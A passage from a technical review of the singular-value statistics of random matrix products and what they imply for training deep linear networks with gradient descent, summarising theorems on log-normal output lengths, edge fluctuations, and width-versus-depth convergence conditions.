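At L = n, the median output length is 0.61, and about one draw in four still lengthens the input. At L = 10n, the median length is 0.0067, and half of the mean squared length comes from the roughly one draw in 260,000 whose squared length exceeds 22,000. The average squared length over a thousand simulated draws would therefore usually be far below the true mean, which is exactly 1.

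Huang and Hanin (2026), in *Top Singular Value in Sum-Products of Random Matrices*, calculated how many networks are needed to recover the mean. They add the end-to-end matrices of m independent networks and divide by √m. For a fixed input, the squared length of the result is close to the average of m independent squared lengths. As m, n and L all grow, this average stays near 1, to leading order in the exponent, only if m is larger than about e^(L/n). At L = 10n, that is about 22,000 networks. With fewer networks, the few with unusually long outputs dominate the sum.

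The logarithm of the length itself has mean −L/(2n) and variance L/(2n). Hanin and Paouris give L/(4n) for both in an informal remark, but this disagrees with the chi-squared calculation.

### Why other weights give the same law

Hanin and Nica proved the log-normal law for a large class of weights and for layers of different widths n₁, …, n_L. The weights must be independent and symmetric around zero, have finite moments, and take no single value with positive probability. After a rescaling that corrects for unequal input and output widths, log ‖Jv‖² is close to normal with mean −β/2 and variance β, where

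β = 2(1/n₁ + ⋯ + 1/n_L) + (μ₄ − 3)(v₁⁴ + v₂⁴ + ⋯)/n₁.

Here μ₄ is the fourth moment of a weight scaled to variance 1, and it equals 3 for a normal distribution. Each layer's contribution to β is proportional to the reciprocal of its width, so one layer of width 10 adds as much as a hundred layers of width 1000.

The fourth moment matters only in the first layer. For a unit input v, the squared length of one layer's output has variance

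[2 + (μ₄ − 3)(v₁⁴ + v₂⁴ + ⋯)]/n.

The sum of fourth powers is 1 if the input has a single nonzero coordinate. The first layer spreads the signal over all n coordinates, which reduces the sum to about 3/n. Each later layer therefore contributes a fourth-moment term of order 1/n², and the sum of L such terms goes to zero as n grows with L/n fixed. For a hundred layers of width 100 and an input with one nonzero coordinate, using uniformly distributed weights, which have μ₄ = 1.8, changes β from 2 to 1.988.

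Hanin and Nica's proof for the moments gives another reason for the ratio L/n. They expand the kth moment of ‖Jv‖² as a sum over sets of k paths, each of which passes through one neuron per layer. A layer contributes a factor of 1 if the paths all use different neurons. Two given paths share a neuron with probability 1/n, in which case the layer typically contributes a factor of 3. With k(k − 1)/2 pairs of paths, the moment is about

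(1 + k(k − 1)/n)ᴸ ≈ e^(k(k−1)L/n).

L/n is the average number of layers in which two random paths meet. In a ReLU network, the random zeroing of neurons gives each meeting more weight, which changes the 2 in β to 5. A ReLU network therefore reaches the same spread of output lengths at 40 percent of the depth of a linear network of the same width.

For fixed L/n, the theorem bounds the error in the distribution of log ‖Jv‖² by a constant times n^(−1/5). At width 1000, n^(−1/5) is already about 0.25 before multiplying by the constant, so the theorem establishes the limit but gives little information about accuracy at realistic widths. This does not matter for Gaussian weights, because the chi-squared product gives the exact distribution at every width and depth.

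### When one direction takes over

L/n also determines whether the largest singular values are well separated. By Newman's formula, the top two Lyapunov exponents differ by

λ₁ − λ₂ = ½[ψ(n/2) − ψ((n − 1)/2)] ≈ 1/(2n).

In a very deep product, log s₁ should therefore exceed log s₂ by about L/(2n). Each logarithm also varies between draws with a standard deviation of about √(L/(2n)). The gap grows in proportion to depth, while the fluctuations grow only as its square root, and the two are about equal at L = 2n. In much shallower networks, the predicted fluctuations are many times the gap, so the top singular values are close together and the approximation that treats them as independent breaks down. In much deeper networks, the gap is much larger than the fluctuations, and s₁ is far larger than s₂.

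Once this happens, nearly every output lies along the single output direction that belongs to s₁. The volume argument behind Newman's formula shows how quickly two outputs become parallel. The area of the parallelogram spanned by two vectors is the product of their lengths and sin θ, where θ is the angle between them. Each Gaussian layer multiplies the squared area by (χ²ₙ/n)(χ²ₙ₋₁/n) and each squared length by a factor distributed like χ²ₙ/n. These factors depend on one another, but the means of their logarithms still add. The mean of log |sin θ| therefore changes per layer by

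½[E log χ²ₙ₋₁ − E log χ²ₙ] = −(λ₁ − λ₂) ≈ −1/(2n).

The equality is exact at every depth. For two perpendicular inputs, the geometric mean of |sin θ| at the output is e^(−L/(2n)). At L = n it is 0.61, an angle of 37°. At L = 10n it is 0.0067, or about 0.4°, so the two outputs lie almost on the same line, pointing in the same or opposite directions.

Hanin and Paouris proved that s₁/s₂ is at least e^(cL/n) with high probability, for some constant c, once L is much larger than n log n. They also showed that the top k exponents are then close to independent normal variables. The error in their joint distribution is at most

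C · [k^(7/2) · n · log² n · log²(L/n) / L]^(1/2).

Even with C = 1 and k = 1, this bound becomes useful at width 100 only beyond about 100,000 layers. Hanin and Paouris expect L much larger than n to be enough for any fixed k, based on calculations with complex-valued weights.

### Fluctuations of the largest singular value

Liu and colleagues found the exact limiting distribution of the largest squared singular value, x₁, for complex Gaussian weights. Their three theorems give the following behavior when the weights have variance 1/n and the depth goes to infinity.

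| Limit of L/n | Center of log x₁ | Size of fluctuations in log x₁ | Limiting law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | log[(L+1)^(L+1)/Lᴸ] | 2^(−1/3)(L/n)^(2/3) | Tracy–Widom |
| γ, finite and positive | log n − γ/2 | order 1 | new family, one law for each γ |
| infinity | (L+1)ψ(n) − L log n | √(L/n) | normal |

The Tracy–Widom law describes the largest eigenvalue of a single large random Hermitian matrix. It has a longer tail toward large values, and its mean is about −1.77. Because this mean is negative and the center in the first row is the logarithm of the Fuss–Catalan edge, the largest singular value is typically a little below the edge. For a hundred layers of width 1000, this approximation puts s₁ near 14, while the edge is at 16.5, with a standard deviation of about 8 percent between draws.

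When L and n grow in proportion, x₁ is of order n, and its relative fluctuations neither vanish nor grow. The new laws approach Tracy–Widom as γ tends to zero and, after rescaling, the normal law as γ tends to infinity. Two previously known families also connect Tracy–Widom to the normal law, both for a single random matrix with an added perturbation or an unusual covariance. Liu and colleagues believe theirs differs from both. They express its distribution functions as infinite series of integrals and list finding a more explicit formula as an open problem.

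The proof depends on a special property of complex Gaussian weights. All correlations between the squared singular values are determinants of a single function of two variables, the correlation kernel. Kuijlaars and Zhang had written this kernel as a double integral. In the version for log x, depth and width appear only through the factor

[Γ(a + n)/Γ(b + n)]^(L+1),

where a and b are the integration variables. Expanding log Γ(a + n) in powers of a gives a linear term, which only shifts the center of the distribution, and a quadratic term. Multiplied by L + 1, the quadratic term has coefficient (L + 1)ψ′(n)/2, which is about L/(2n). The cubic term is of order L/n² and vanishes when L/n has a finite limit. The ratio L/n is then the only parameter left in the limiting kernel.

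Akemann, Burda and Kieburg (2018), in *From Integrable to Chaotic Systems*, independently derived the same transition by a less rigorous route. They started from very deep products, in which each exponent has its own narrow normal distribution, and asked when neighboring distributions begin to overlap. For the jth smallest exponent of a complex product, the standard deviation divided by the spacing is about

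√(j/L).

At the top of the spectrum j = n, so the ratio is √(n/L) (or √(2n/L) for real weights) and the overlap begins near L = n. For the smallest singular values, the ratio is small in any deep network, whatever its width. In a hundred-layer network of width 1000, the few smallest singular values are therefore well separated, while those with j much larger than 100 overlap. Liu and colleagues likewise describe no transition from Tracy–Widom to normal statistics at the lower end of the spectrum.

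Akemann and colleagues also connected the crossover to Dyson Brownian motion, a model of particles on a line that move randomly and repel one another with a force inversely proportional to their distance. The particles represent the exponents, rescaled so that neighbors are one unit apart on average, and time corresponds to the ratio n/L. At time zero the particles are at fixed, evenly spaced positions, like the exponents of a very deep product. As time passes, their random motion and repulsion produce the spacing statistics of a large random Hermitian matrix, which are also those of a very wide product.

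Simulations tested whether the result extends beyond Gaussian weights, using products of 250 matrices of size 30 × 30. One set had complex Gaussian entries, and another had entries with only a few possible values. In a third, each factor was the sum of two consecutive Gaussian matrices, so neighboring layers were not independent. The exponents near the middle of the spectrum agreed well with the predicted density for all three sets. However, with 1,192 draws per set, the statistical error was about 10 percent, and one parameter was adjusted along the curve to improve the fit at this small width.

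*Extremal singular values of random matrix products and Brownian motion on GL(N,C)* (2022) proves a result of this kind for the largest singular values when the factors' distribution is unchanged by right multiplication by any unitary matrix. If depth and width grow in proportion, the largest values of log s have the same limit as Dyson Brownian motion with evenly spaced drifts. This holds for all such factors, regardless of how their singular values are distributed.

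### What is known for real weights

Neural networks normally have real weights, for which part of this picture is still unproved. The log-normal law for a fixed input and the uniform law for the whole spectrum both hold. Hanin and Paouris's theorem covers the top exponents of networks much deeper than they are wide. But Huang and Hanin wrote in July 2026 that they knew of no precise description of the largest singular value when L/n tends to a finite positive constant. Liu and colleagues had already listed this case as an open problem. They also listed the problem of proving that real products go from the real version of the Tracy–Widom law to the normal law. Exact formulas exist for real Gaussian products too, but Hanin and Nica call them significantly more complicated than the complex ones.

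The approximate size of s₁ is still easy to find. For a single unit input v, the volume bound behind Newman's formula reduces to q s₁ ≤ ‖Jv‖ ≤ s₁, where q is the size of v's component along the input direction that J stretches most. This q is typically about 1/√n and rarely much smaller, so at every depth and width, s₁ is at least ‖Jv‖ and seldom more than a modest multiple of √n ‖Jv‖.

When a network is much deeper than it is wide, s₁ dominates the other singular values and ‖Jv‖ is close to q s₁. For a thousand layers of width 100, a typical output has length e^(−5), and dividing by a typical q gives an estimate of about 0.1 for s₁, so a typical network shrinks every input. The wide-network formula √(eL) gives 52, which is several hundred times too large and wrongly predicts strong amplification.

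### Layers of unequal width

Liu and colleagues extended their result for the intermediate regime to rectangular layers by replacing L/n with the sum of the reciprocals of all the dimensions, including the input dimension. Gu (2025), in *Edge statistics for singular values of products of rectangular complex Ginibre matrices*, proved the other two cases for complex Gaussian layers, with the input dimension as the smallest. The upper edge has Tracy–Widom statistics when the sum tends to zero, and each of the largest singular values has normal fluctuations when the sum tends to infinity. The abstract swaps these two regimes, but deep, narrow products have normal fluctuations according to the theorems, the definition of the ratio and the introduction's summary of the square case.

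For example, a 10-dimensional input followed by a hundred layers of width 1000 gives a sum of 1/10 + 100/1000 = 0.2. If all the layers had width 10, the sum would be 1/10 + 100/10 = 10.1. The difference comes from the hidden-layer widths, as in Hanin and Nica's formula for β.

Gu also found the edge of the spectrum for unequal widths. Let n₀ be the input dimension and n₁, …, n_L the widths of the layers. The edge depends on the positive number z that solves

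1/(n₀ + z) + 1/(n₁ + z) + ⋯ + 1/(n_L + z) = 1/z.

With weights of variance 1, the largest squared singular value is then close to (n₀ + z)(n₁ + z)⋯(n_L + z)/z. If every width is n, the solution is z = n/L. Dividing by nᴸ to restore the usual variance gives (L+1)^(L+1)/Lᴸ, the edge for square layers.

The transition also occurs for layers that lie between Gaussian and unitary ones (the complex counterpart of orthogonal matrices). One can make such a layer by cutting an n × n block out of a larger, m × m random unitary matrix. *Local Statistics of Singular Values for Products of Truncated Unitary Matrices* (2025) shows that the controlling ratio for L such layers is

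(L + 1)/n − L/m.

Each layer adds 1/n − 1/m. If m is much larger than n, the block behaves like a Gaussian matrix and adds the full 1/n. If m = 2n, it adds half as much, so a network needs twice the depth to reach the same ratio. If m = n, the layer is unitary and adds nothing.

### The same matrix in every layer

If all L layers share one weight matrix W, as the time steps of a linear recurrent network do, then J = Wᴸ. For fixed depth and growing width, the squared singular values still follow the Fuss–Catalan distribution. But this limit fails at much smaller depths than for independent layers. Seleznova and Dörnemann (2026), in *Large Powers of Ginibre Matrices*, studied the mean squared singular value of Wᴸ for a complex Gaussian W with entries of variance 1/n. Its expected value

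- tends to 1 if L/√n tends to 0,
- tends to 2 sinh(c²/2)/c² if L/√n tends to a constant c, and
- grows without bound if L/√n tends to infinity.

The limit is 1.04 for c = 1, 1.8 for c = 2 and 10 for c = 3. For a hundred layers of width 1000, the exact formula gives about 14, whereas with independent layers the expected value is 1 at every depth.

Repeated neurons along a path may explain why √n replaces n when layers share weights. If a path passes through the same neuron number in two layers, it uses the same weights again, whereas independent layers would have unrelated weights there. A path through L layers has about L²/2 pairs of positions, and each pair coincides with probability 1/n. Repeats therefore become common when L is comparable to √n, as in the birthday problem with L people and n possible birthdays.

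The exact formula comes from an identity between singular values and eigenvalues. The expected mean squared singular value of Wᴸ equals

E|tr W^(L+1)|²/(L + 1).

|tr W^(L+1)|² expands into a sum over pairs of closed loops, each with L + 1 matrix entries. Taking its expectation means pairing every entry in one loop with an entry in the other. Removing one such pair opens the two loops into two paths of length L with the same endpoints. These pairs of paths are the terms in the expected sum of squared singular values. The trace depends only on the eigenvalues of W, whose joint distribution is known explicitly.

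Growth in the mean does not at first come from rare draws, as it might in a network with independent layers. Seleznova and Dörnemann proved that the relative variance of the mean squared singular value tends to zero until L² is close to

(n/2)(log n − log log n).

Between √n and this depth, almost every draw amplifies by about the same amount, and that amount grows. The range is narrow in practice, running from about 32 to about 50 at width 1,000. In simulations with 10,000 draws at widths from 100 to 2,000, the mean squared singular value concentrated around its expected value in this range, but only slowly as the width grew.

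When the layers share weights, the long-run growth rate at fixed width varies from draw to draw, because s₁^(1/L) tends to the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of W, whereas independent layers have the same Lyapunov exponents in almost every draw. For real Gaussian matrices, the expected mean squared singular value is at least as large as for complex ones, so amplification again begins by the time L is of order √n. It is still an open question whether the fluctuations follow the same pattern.

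## How the spectrum controls gradient descent

The speed of training depends on the products of layers that appear in the gradient. Let the columns of X be the training inputs and the columns of Y the desired outputs. The error matrix is E = JX − Y, and the loss is half the sum of its squared entries,

ℓ = ½‖E‖².

At every step, gradient descent replaces each weight matrix Wᵢ by Wᵢ − η ∂ℓ/∂Wᵢ, where the learning rate η is a positive number.

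For layer i, write Aᵢ = W_L ⋯ Wᵢ₊₁ for the product of the layers above it and Bᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ ⋯ W₁ for the product of the layers below. For the top layer Aᵢ is the identity, and for the bottom layer Bᵢ is. Then J = AᵢWᵢBᵢ, so adding a small matrix Δ to Wᵢ changes the outputs by AᵢΔBᵢX. The loss changes by the sum of the entrywise products of this matrix with E, which gives

∂ℓ/∂Wᵢ = Aᵢᵀ E (BᵢX)ᵀ.

The matrix Aᵢᵀ carries the error backward from the output to layer i, and BᵢX is the input to layer i. If either product shrinks some direction to almost nothing, layer i gets almost no gradient for that direction.

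### The Gram matrix P

One step changes all L layers at once. To first order in η, the separate changes add up, and E changes by

−η Σᵢ AᵢAᵢᵀ E (BᵢX)ᵀ(BᵢX).

This expression is linear in E, so one large matrix can represent it. Stack the columns of E into a single vector e. For symmetric matrices M and N, replacing E by MEN multiplies e by the Kronecker product N ⊗ M, whose eigenvalues are all the products of an eigenvalue of N and an eigenvalue of M. The error therefore follows the recursion

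e(t+1) ≈ (I − ηP) e(t), with P = Σᵢ (BᵢX)ᵀ(BᵢX) ⊗ AᵢAᵢᵀ.

P is a Gram matrix, which is a matrix of inner products. Its entries are the inner products between the gradients of the network's individual outputs with respect to all the weights.

The eigenvalues μ of P are never negative. Each step multiplies the component of the error along an eigenvector by 1 − ημ. That component shrinks only if ημ is between 0 and 2, so the largest eigenvalue caps the learning rate at 2/μ_max. With η = 1/μ_max, the slowest component shrinks by a factor of 1 − μ_min/μ_max per step, and reducing it to a fraction ε of its starting size takes about

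(μ_max/μ_min) · log(1/ε)

steps. If the ratio is 100, reducing every component to 1 percent takes about 460 steps. P also has eigenvalues of exactly zero when the training inputs are linearly dependent. They belong to errors that no linear map can remove, so μ_min here means the smallest eigenvalue among the other components.

For a single layer, P = XᵀX ⊗ I, and the recursion is the one for gradient descent on ordinary linear regression. For L square orthogonal layers, every Aᵢ and Bᵢ preserves lengths, so P = L · XᵀX ⊗ I. Every eigenvalue is L times larger and the cap on the learning rate is L times lower. These factors cancel, so the number of steps does not depend on depth.

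Gaussian layers can be much worse. With two square Gaussian layers and the identity matrix as input, the data fill all n directions equally, and the eigenvalues of P are all the sums of one squared singular value of W₁ and one of W₂. The largest is near 8 and the smallest is of order 1/n², so at width 100 their ratio is roughly 10⁵. If P stays as it was at the start, gradient descent needs hundreds of thousands of steps to learn the slowest component, even with only two layers.

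### Why weak directions wait

P changes during training because it depends on the weights. Saxe and colleagues solved the whole course of learning exactly for one case. They assume that XXᵀ is the identity and that, at the start of training, the singular vectors of neighboring layers align with each other and those at the two ends of the network align with the singular vectors of YXᵀ. The network then splits into separate modes, each behaving like a network of width 1 with weights a₁, …, a_L. The strength of a mode is the product u = a₁a₂⋯a_L, and training drives it toward a target strength c, a singular value of YXᵀ.

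If the L weights of a mode start out equal, they stay equal. For small η, with t counting steps, Saxe and colleagues obtain

du/dt = η · L u^(2−2/L) · (c − u).

The factor L u^(2−2/L) is the eigenvalue of P for this mode. It equals the sum over layers of the squared product of the other L − 1 weights. The factor is constant for one layer. For two or more layers, it is small when u is small, so a weak mode learns slowly at first and faster as u grows, which produces a long plateau followed by a quick rise.

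While u is much smaller than c, the last factor is close to c and the equation is easy to integrate. From a starting strength u₀, the wait is about

- log(c/u₀)/(2ηc) for two layers, and
- u₀^(−(1−2/L))/((L − 2)ηc) for three or more.

The delay from a small starting strength u₀ grows logarithmically in 1/u₀ with two layers and as a power of 1/u₀ with more. Saxe and colleagues also found that the best learning rate for such a mode falls as 1/(Lc²). With c = 1, u₀ = 0.001 and η = 1/L, the equation gives about 7 steps to reach half the target at two layers, 27 at three and 315 at ten. For a fixed starting strength, the delay approaches a finite limit of order c/u₀ as depth increases, which is about 1,000 steps in this example.

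u₀ itself depends on depth. If each of the L weights starts at a₀ < 1, then u₀ = a₀ᴸ, and the wait for three or more layers is proportional to a₀^(−(L−2)), which is exponential in depth. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026) proved in *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* that the same law holds for randomly oriented layers when the starting weights are small enough. They study networks with one output and Gaussian weights whose standard deviation is g times the usual 1/√n. The time to escape the neighborhood of zero is of order log(1/g) for two layers and g^(−(L−2)) for more.

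The formula for u does not apply directly to the smallest singular values of a Gaussian product with the usual variance. The product's weak directions are randomly oriented relative to the data and the target, so a mode of the target generally has some overlap with stronger directions too, except at width 1, where there is only one direction.

### Exponential time at width 1

With one neuron per layer, J is the product of L numbers. In *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Shamir (2018) considers a loss f(J) that increases for all J above −½ and reaches its lowest values only below that point. An example is (J + 1)², the squared error when the target output for the input 1 is −1. The starting weights are independent, with mean zero, variance 1 and an average absolute value below 1. The probability that a weight lies within a distance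 *a* of zero must also be at most proportional to *a*. Gaussian weights meet these conditions.

Under these assumptions, there are positive constants C₁ and C₂ such that gradient descent with any learning rate up to e^(C₁L) needs at least e^(C₂L) steps to bring the loss within a fixed distance of its minimum. This fails with probability exponentially small in L.

The proof starts from the gradient for one weight, which is f′(J) times the product of the other L − 1 weights. A standard normal weight has a mean absolute value of 0.80, so at 50 layers the expected size of that product is about 0.00002. Markov's inequality turns this expectation into a bound that holds with high probability. It is harder to rule out a rapid increase in the gradient once the weights start to move. Shamir shows that the gradient remains exponentially small throughout a ball around the starting point. The ball is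 also exponentially small, but each step is so much smaller that gradient descent needs exponentially many steps to leave it. Inside the ball, J stays near zero, far from the target.

Starting every weight near 1 does not help if the target is −1, because J has to pass through zero to get there. All the weights first fall together, and once they are near ¾, J is about (¾)ᴸ and the gradient has nearly vanished. Learning resumes when one weight becomes negative, which Shamir proves also takes exponentially many steps. Orthogonal initial weights, which at width 1 can only be 1 or −1, may never reach the target if their product has the wrong sign. For squared error, Shamir also gives a nearly matching upper bound on the number of steps, with an exponent that grows like L up to logarithmic factors.

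*A Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent for Deep Linear Neural Networks* guarantees fast convergence under assumptions that rule out such a passage through zero. It assumes that the inputs are whitened, that every hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output, that the weights of neighboring layers start approximately balanced in size, and that the initial loss is lower than that of any rank-deficient J. Because the loss only decreases during training, J can never become rank-deficient. In the example above, the last condition fails because the loss is 4 at the start, where J = 1, but 1 at J = 0.

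Shamir tested whether the slowdown also occurs at larger widths by training products of two to eight 25 × 25 matrices to equal minus the identity. Each combination of depth and type of starting weights had 50 runs of at most a billion steps. For Gaussian weights of variance 1/n, the number of steps appeared to grow exponentially with depth. Reversing the sign of one Gaussian layer leaves its distribution unchanged, so the minus sign in the target does not explain this growth. The smallest singular values matter most when the target uses all 25 directions, as this one does. With other loss functions, Shamir found that exponential times could occur but were not particularly common. In more than one dimension, a path from one matrix to another can go around any given point, including zero.

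### Wide Gaussian networks train at full speed

Du and Hu (2019), in *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, proved that enough width removes the exponential dependence on depth. Let r be the rank of X, let σ₁ and σ_r be its largest and smallest nonzero singular values, and let d_out be the number of outputs. The condition number that appears in their theorem is that of XᵀX,

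κ_X = (σ₁/σ_r)²,

the square of the condition number of X itself. The theorem also involves b, the largest singular value of the best linear map from inputs to outputs. Hidden layers all have width n, and the weights start Gaussian with variance 1. A fixed factor of 1/√(n^(L−1) d_out) in front of the product preserves the expected squared length of every input, and it multiplies P by its own square.

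Suppose that

n ≥ C · L · r · κ_X³ · [d_out(1 + b²) + log(r/δ)] and n ≥ C · L log L

for a large enough constant C, and that η is at most d_out/(3Lσ₁²). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every step shrinks the gap between the loss and its minimum by at least a factor of

1 − ηLσ_r²/(4d_out).

At the largest allowed learning rate, this is 1 − 1/(12κ_X). The number of steps needed to reach a gap of ε is therefore proportional to κ_X log(1/ε), as in one-layer regression, and does not depend on depth. The theorem requires no further assumptions about the data or the target.

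Its proof first shows that passing a single vector through up to L Gaussian layers changes its length, after rescaling, by at most 10 percent when n is much larger than L, except with a probability that is exponentially small in n/L. It then extends this to every vector in the r-dimensional space of the data, using a grid of about 300ʳ points that comes within 0.01 of every unit vector in that space. If n/L exceeds a constant times r, the layers nearly preserve length at all the grid points simultaneously, and hence for every vector in the space. The same argument, applied to the transposed layers, covers the d_out output directions. The eigenvalues of P therefore lie between about 0.3Lσ_r²/d_out and 3Lσ₁²/d_out.

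This describes P only at the start. To show that the bounds survive training, Du and Hu use an induction over steps. As long as P stays well-conditioned, the error shrinks geometrically, so the steps add up to a limited total movement. Each weight matrix moves by at most

R = 24√(B d_out) σ₁/(Lσ_r²),

where B is a bound on the initial loss. R does not depend on n, whereas the matrices themselves grow with n, so in a wide network the relative change is small and P stays well-conditioned for the next step.

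The high powers in the width condition come from this part of the proof rather than from the initial spectrum. When two layers change together, the block of layers between them multiplies the effect, and this block connects directly to neither the data nor the outputs. Du and Hu bound its largest singular value by a constant times √L, which is consistent with the value √(eL) for very wide layers. Controlling all combinations of changes then requires n to exceed a multiple of L³R²κ_X. Since R² contains 1/L², this requirement is linear in L, and the other factors of R² contribute r, d_out and κ_X². Keeping P well-conditioned at the start requires a much smaller width, about L times the larger of r and d_out. Du and Hu left open whether their condition could be weakened.

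### Why a nearly singular J need not slow training

The theorem seems to conflict with the growth of κ, which rises by a factor of order √n with each added layer of a wide Gaussian product.

Each term of P pairs BᵢX, which has the data at one end, with Aᵢ, which has the outputs at the other. For the smallest eigenvalue of P to be large enough, BᵢX must not shrink any of the r data directions too much, and Aᵢᵀ must not shrink any of the d_out output directions too much. Both conditions are easy to meet when r and d_out are small compared with n/L, because a random layer nearly preserves all lengths within a low-dimensional subspace. A square block of layers nearly annihilates some direction that neither the data nor the errors use, but this does not matter because P contains no such block on its own.

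For example, in a network with ten layers, 1000 inputs, hidden layers of width 1000 and 10 outputs, the first nine layers are square, and their product has a condition number of about 3 × 10¹⁸. If the network is trained on 10 perpendicular inputs of length 1, Lr/n is 0.1. With weights of variance 1/n, the edges of the spectrum on a small subspace then give singular values between about 0.71 and 1.34 for the longest products in P. Adding the bounds for the ten terms shows that all the eigenvalues of P lie between about 4 and 23. The largest is less than 6 times the smallest, so at the start of training no component of the error shrinks much more slowly than the rest.

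If r is comparable to n, this protection disappears, as it did in the two-layer example with data in all n directions. The relevant quantities are Lr/n and the corresponding ratio for the outputs, not L/n alone. A network can therefore train quickly on one dataset and very slowly on another from the same starting weights.

The weak directions remain after training, as do the strong directions that the data did not use. The gradient for the first layer ends in Xᵀ, so gradient descent never changes how W₁ acts on inputs perpendicular to all the training inputs. The network's response to those inputs therefore stays partly random. This does not increase the training loss, but it can affect the output for new inputs that contain noise.

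### Orthogonal weights need no extra width

Hu, Xiao and Pennington (2020), in *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks*, applied the same method to orthogonal starting weights. Their layers are random orthogonal matrices multiplied by √n, with the same fixed factor in front, and the first and last layers are rectangular matrices with perpendicular columns or rows. Let r̃ be the stable rank of X. If n is at least the input dimension and

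n ≥ C · r̃ · κ_X² · [d_out(1 + b²) + log(r/δ)],

then for η up to d_out/(2Lσ₁²), each step shrinks the gap to the minimum loss by at least a factor of 1 − ηLσ_r²/(2d_out), with probability at least 1 − δ. The required width does not depend on L.

Every block of layers now starts as an exact multiple of a length-preserving map, so the √L from the Gaussian proof is absent. If each of the L matrices, of size √n, moves by at most R, the relative change in any block is at most

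(1 + R/√n)ᴸ − 1.

This is below 0.1 if n exceeds a constant times (LR)². As before, R is proportional to 1/L, so the depth cancels. A deeper network has more layers, but the weights in each layer have to change less.

### Narrow Gaussian networks get stuck

Hu and colleagues also proved that Gaussian weights need the extra width. They assume that every dimension of the network, including the input and output dimensions, is at most of order L^(1−γ) for some γ between 0 and 1. They also assume that the data and the desired outputs have total size of order 1 and that some linear map fits them exactly. The variances may differ between layers, provided that the expected squared output length grows no faster than a power of L and no single layer shrinks its input by more than a power of L. There is then a constant c such that, for any learning rate up to e^(cL^γ), with probability at least 0.9,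 the loss stays between 0.4‖Y‖² and 0.6‖Y‖² for a number of steps exponential in L^γ. Setting γ = 1 gives networks of bounded width, including Shamir's width-1 networks.

The cause is that typical signals shrink in networks that are deeper than they are wide. For Gaussian weights of variance 1/n, L/10 layers reduce the expected length of a fixed vector by a factor of at least e^(C₃L/n), for some positive constant C₃. Under the assumption on n, this factor is exponentially large in L^γ. An argument using grids of test vectors extends the bound to all vectors. With high probability, every block of at least L/10 consecutive layers shrinks every input almost to zero, including inputs along the directions of the data.

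Every layer has a long run of layers either above or below it, so every gradient contains such a block and is therefore exponentially small. As in Shamir's proof, the gradients stay that small within a small neighborhood that gradient descent takes exponentially many steps to leave. The outputs there are nearly zero, so the loss is close to ½‖Y‖², the loss of a network that always outputs zero.

Together with Du and Hu's theorem, this shows that the width a Gaussian network needs for efficient training grows nearly in proportion to its depth L. The upper and lower bounds are close only in their dependence on L, because the upper bound also contains r, d_out and κ_X³, which the lower bound does not.

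### The boundary in experiments

Hu and colleagues tested the predictions on linear networks with widths from 10 to 1,000 and depths from 1 to 700. Every network had the same synthetic task, which was to learn a random linear map from 1,024 dimensions to 10 outputs using 16 random inputs. They trained each network once from Gaussian and once from orthogonal initial weights, and recorded the loss relative to its starting value after 1,258 and 10,000 steps.

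For both kinds of weights, the networks separated sharply into those that had learned and those that had barely started. The boundary was a straight line with width proportional to depth for Gaussian weights, but stayed at a roughly constant width for orthogonal weights. Since all the networks had the same data, Lr/n is constant along the Gaussian line, so the starting spectrum on the data directions should be about the same everywhere on it.

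The orthogonal theorem requires n to be at least the input dimension, which is 1024 here, but all the widths in the experiment are smaller. Depth-independent training therefore seems to hold under weaker conditions than the proof needs. The task is a weak test of the dependence on κ_X, because sixteen random vectors in 1024 dimensions are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, which makes κ_X only about 1.6.

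### Newer theorems

Recent work has mostly changed the setting of these theorems. For two layers, *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (2026) proves that continuous training from Gaussian weights converges at a geometric rate once the width exceeds a constant times one outer dimension of the network plus log(2/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The result also holds for gradient descent with sufficiently small steps. Du and Hu's condition instead contains the product of the data rank and the output dimension.

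Laus, Parkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks*, added weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, to gradient descent. Their networks reconstruct signals from a smaller number of linear measurements, and the signals lie in an unknown low-dimensional subspace. When training starts from Gaussian weights, each step at first multiplies the error by at most 1 − 1/(32κ²), where κ is the condition number of the matrix of training signals. Once the error is small, weight decay shrinks the network's response to measurement directions absent from the data to a negative power of n. Ordinary gradient descent leaves this random response in place. In simulations with five layers of width 400, networks trained with weight decay were considerably more robust to noisy measurements. The theorem requires the width to grow as an unspecified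 power of L, so it does not improve on Du and Hu's linear dependence.

The weights stay close to their initial values in both Du and Hu's proof and Hu and colleagues' proof for orthogonal weights. *Infinite-Width Limit of Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Chizat, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a different scaling, in which the output weights start smaller by a factor of √n and the layers have different learning rates. The network still has a well-defined limit as n grows, but its training remains nonlinear in the weights, so it cannot be described with a fixed P. In continuous time, this infinitely wide network converges exponentially to the smallest linear map that minimizes the loss. The detailed proofs are for three layers. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) also goes beyond a fixed P, with a theory of training on random data that includes the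 effects of width, depth and the amount of data.

When P is free to grow, depth can even help. Watanabe and colleagues study inputs whose variances fall off as i^(−a) over the directions i = 1, 2, … and a target whose coefficients fall off as i^(−b). They measure the difficulty of the task by

p = (a + 2b − 1)/a,

which is small when much of the target lies in directions where the inputs barely vary. In a one-layer network, the loss falls with training time as t^(−p). In a deeper one, P grows as J grows, and for p < 1 the target is so large that J keeps growing as the network learns more directions. Learning therefore keeps accelerating. Combining their growth law for J with the relation between J and P gives a loss that falls as

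t^(−pL/(1 + p(L−1))).

For p = ½, the exponent rises from 0.5 with one layer to 0.67 with two and 0.83 with five. For p > 1, the size of J levels off and depth does not change the exponent. Time is measured from the escape from zero, which takes longer in deeper networks. The analysis treats training as continuous, but with discrete steps a growing P lowers the largest stable learning rate, which could cancel part of the gain.

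Changing the architecture can remove the dependence on L/n. In a residual network, each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) proves that, for any fixed number of gradient steps of bounded size, the output of such a network approaches the same limit however width and depth go to infinity. The error is at most a constant times n^(−1/2) + L^(−1/2), with no term in L/n. The constant depends on the number of steps, so the theorem does not bound the training time needed to reach a low loss.

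## Starting weights and architectures that keep the product well-conditioned

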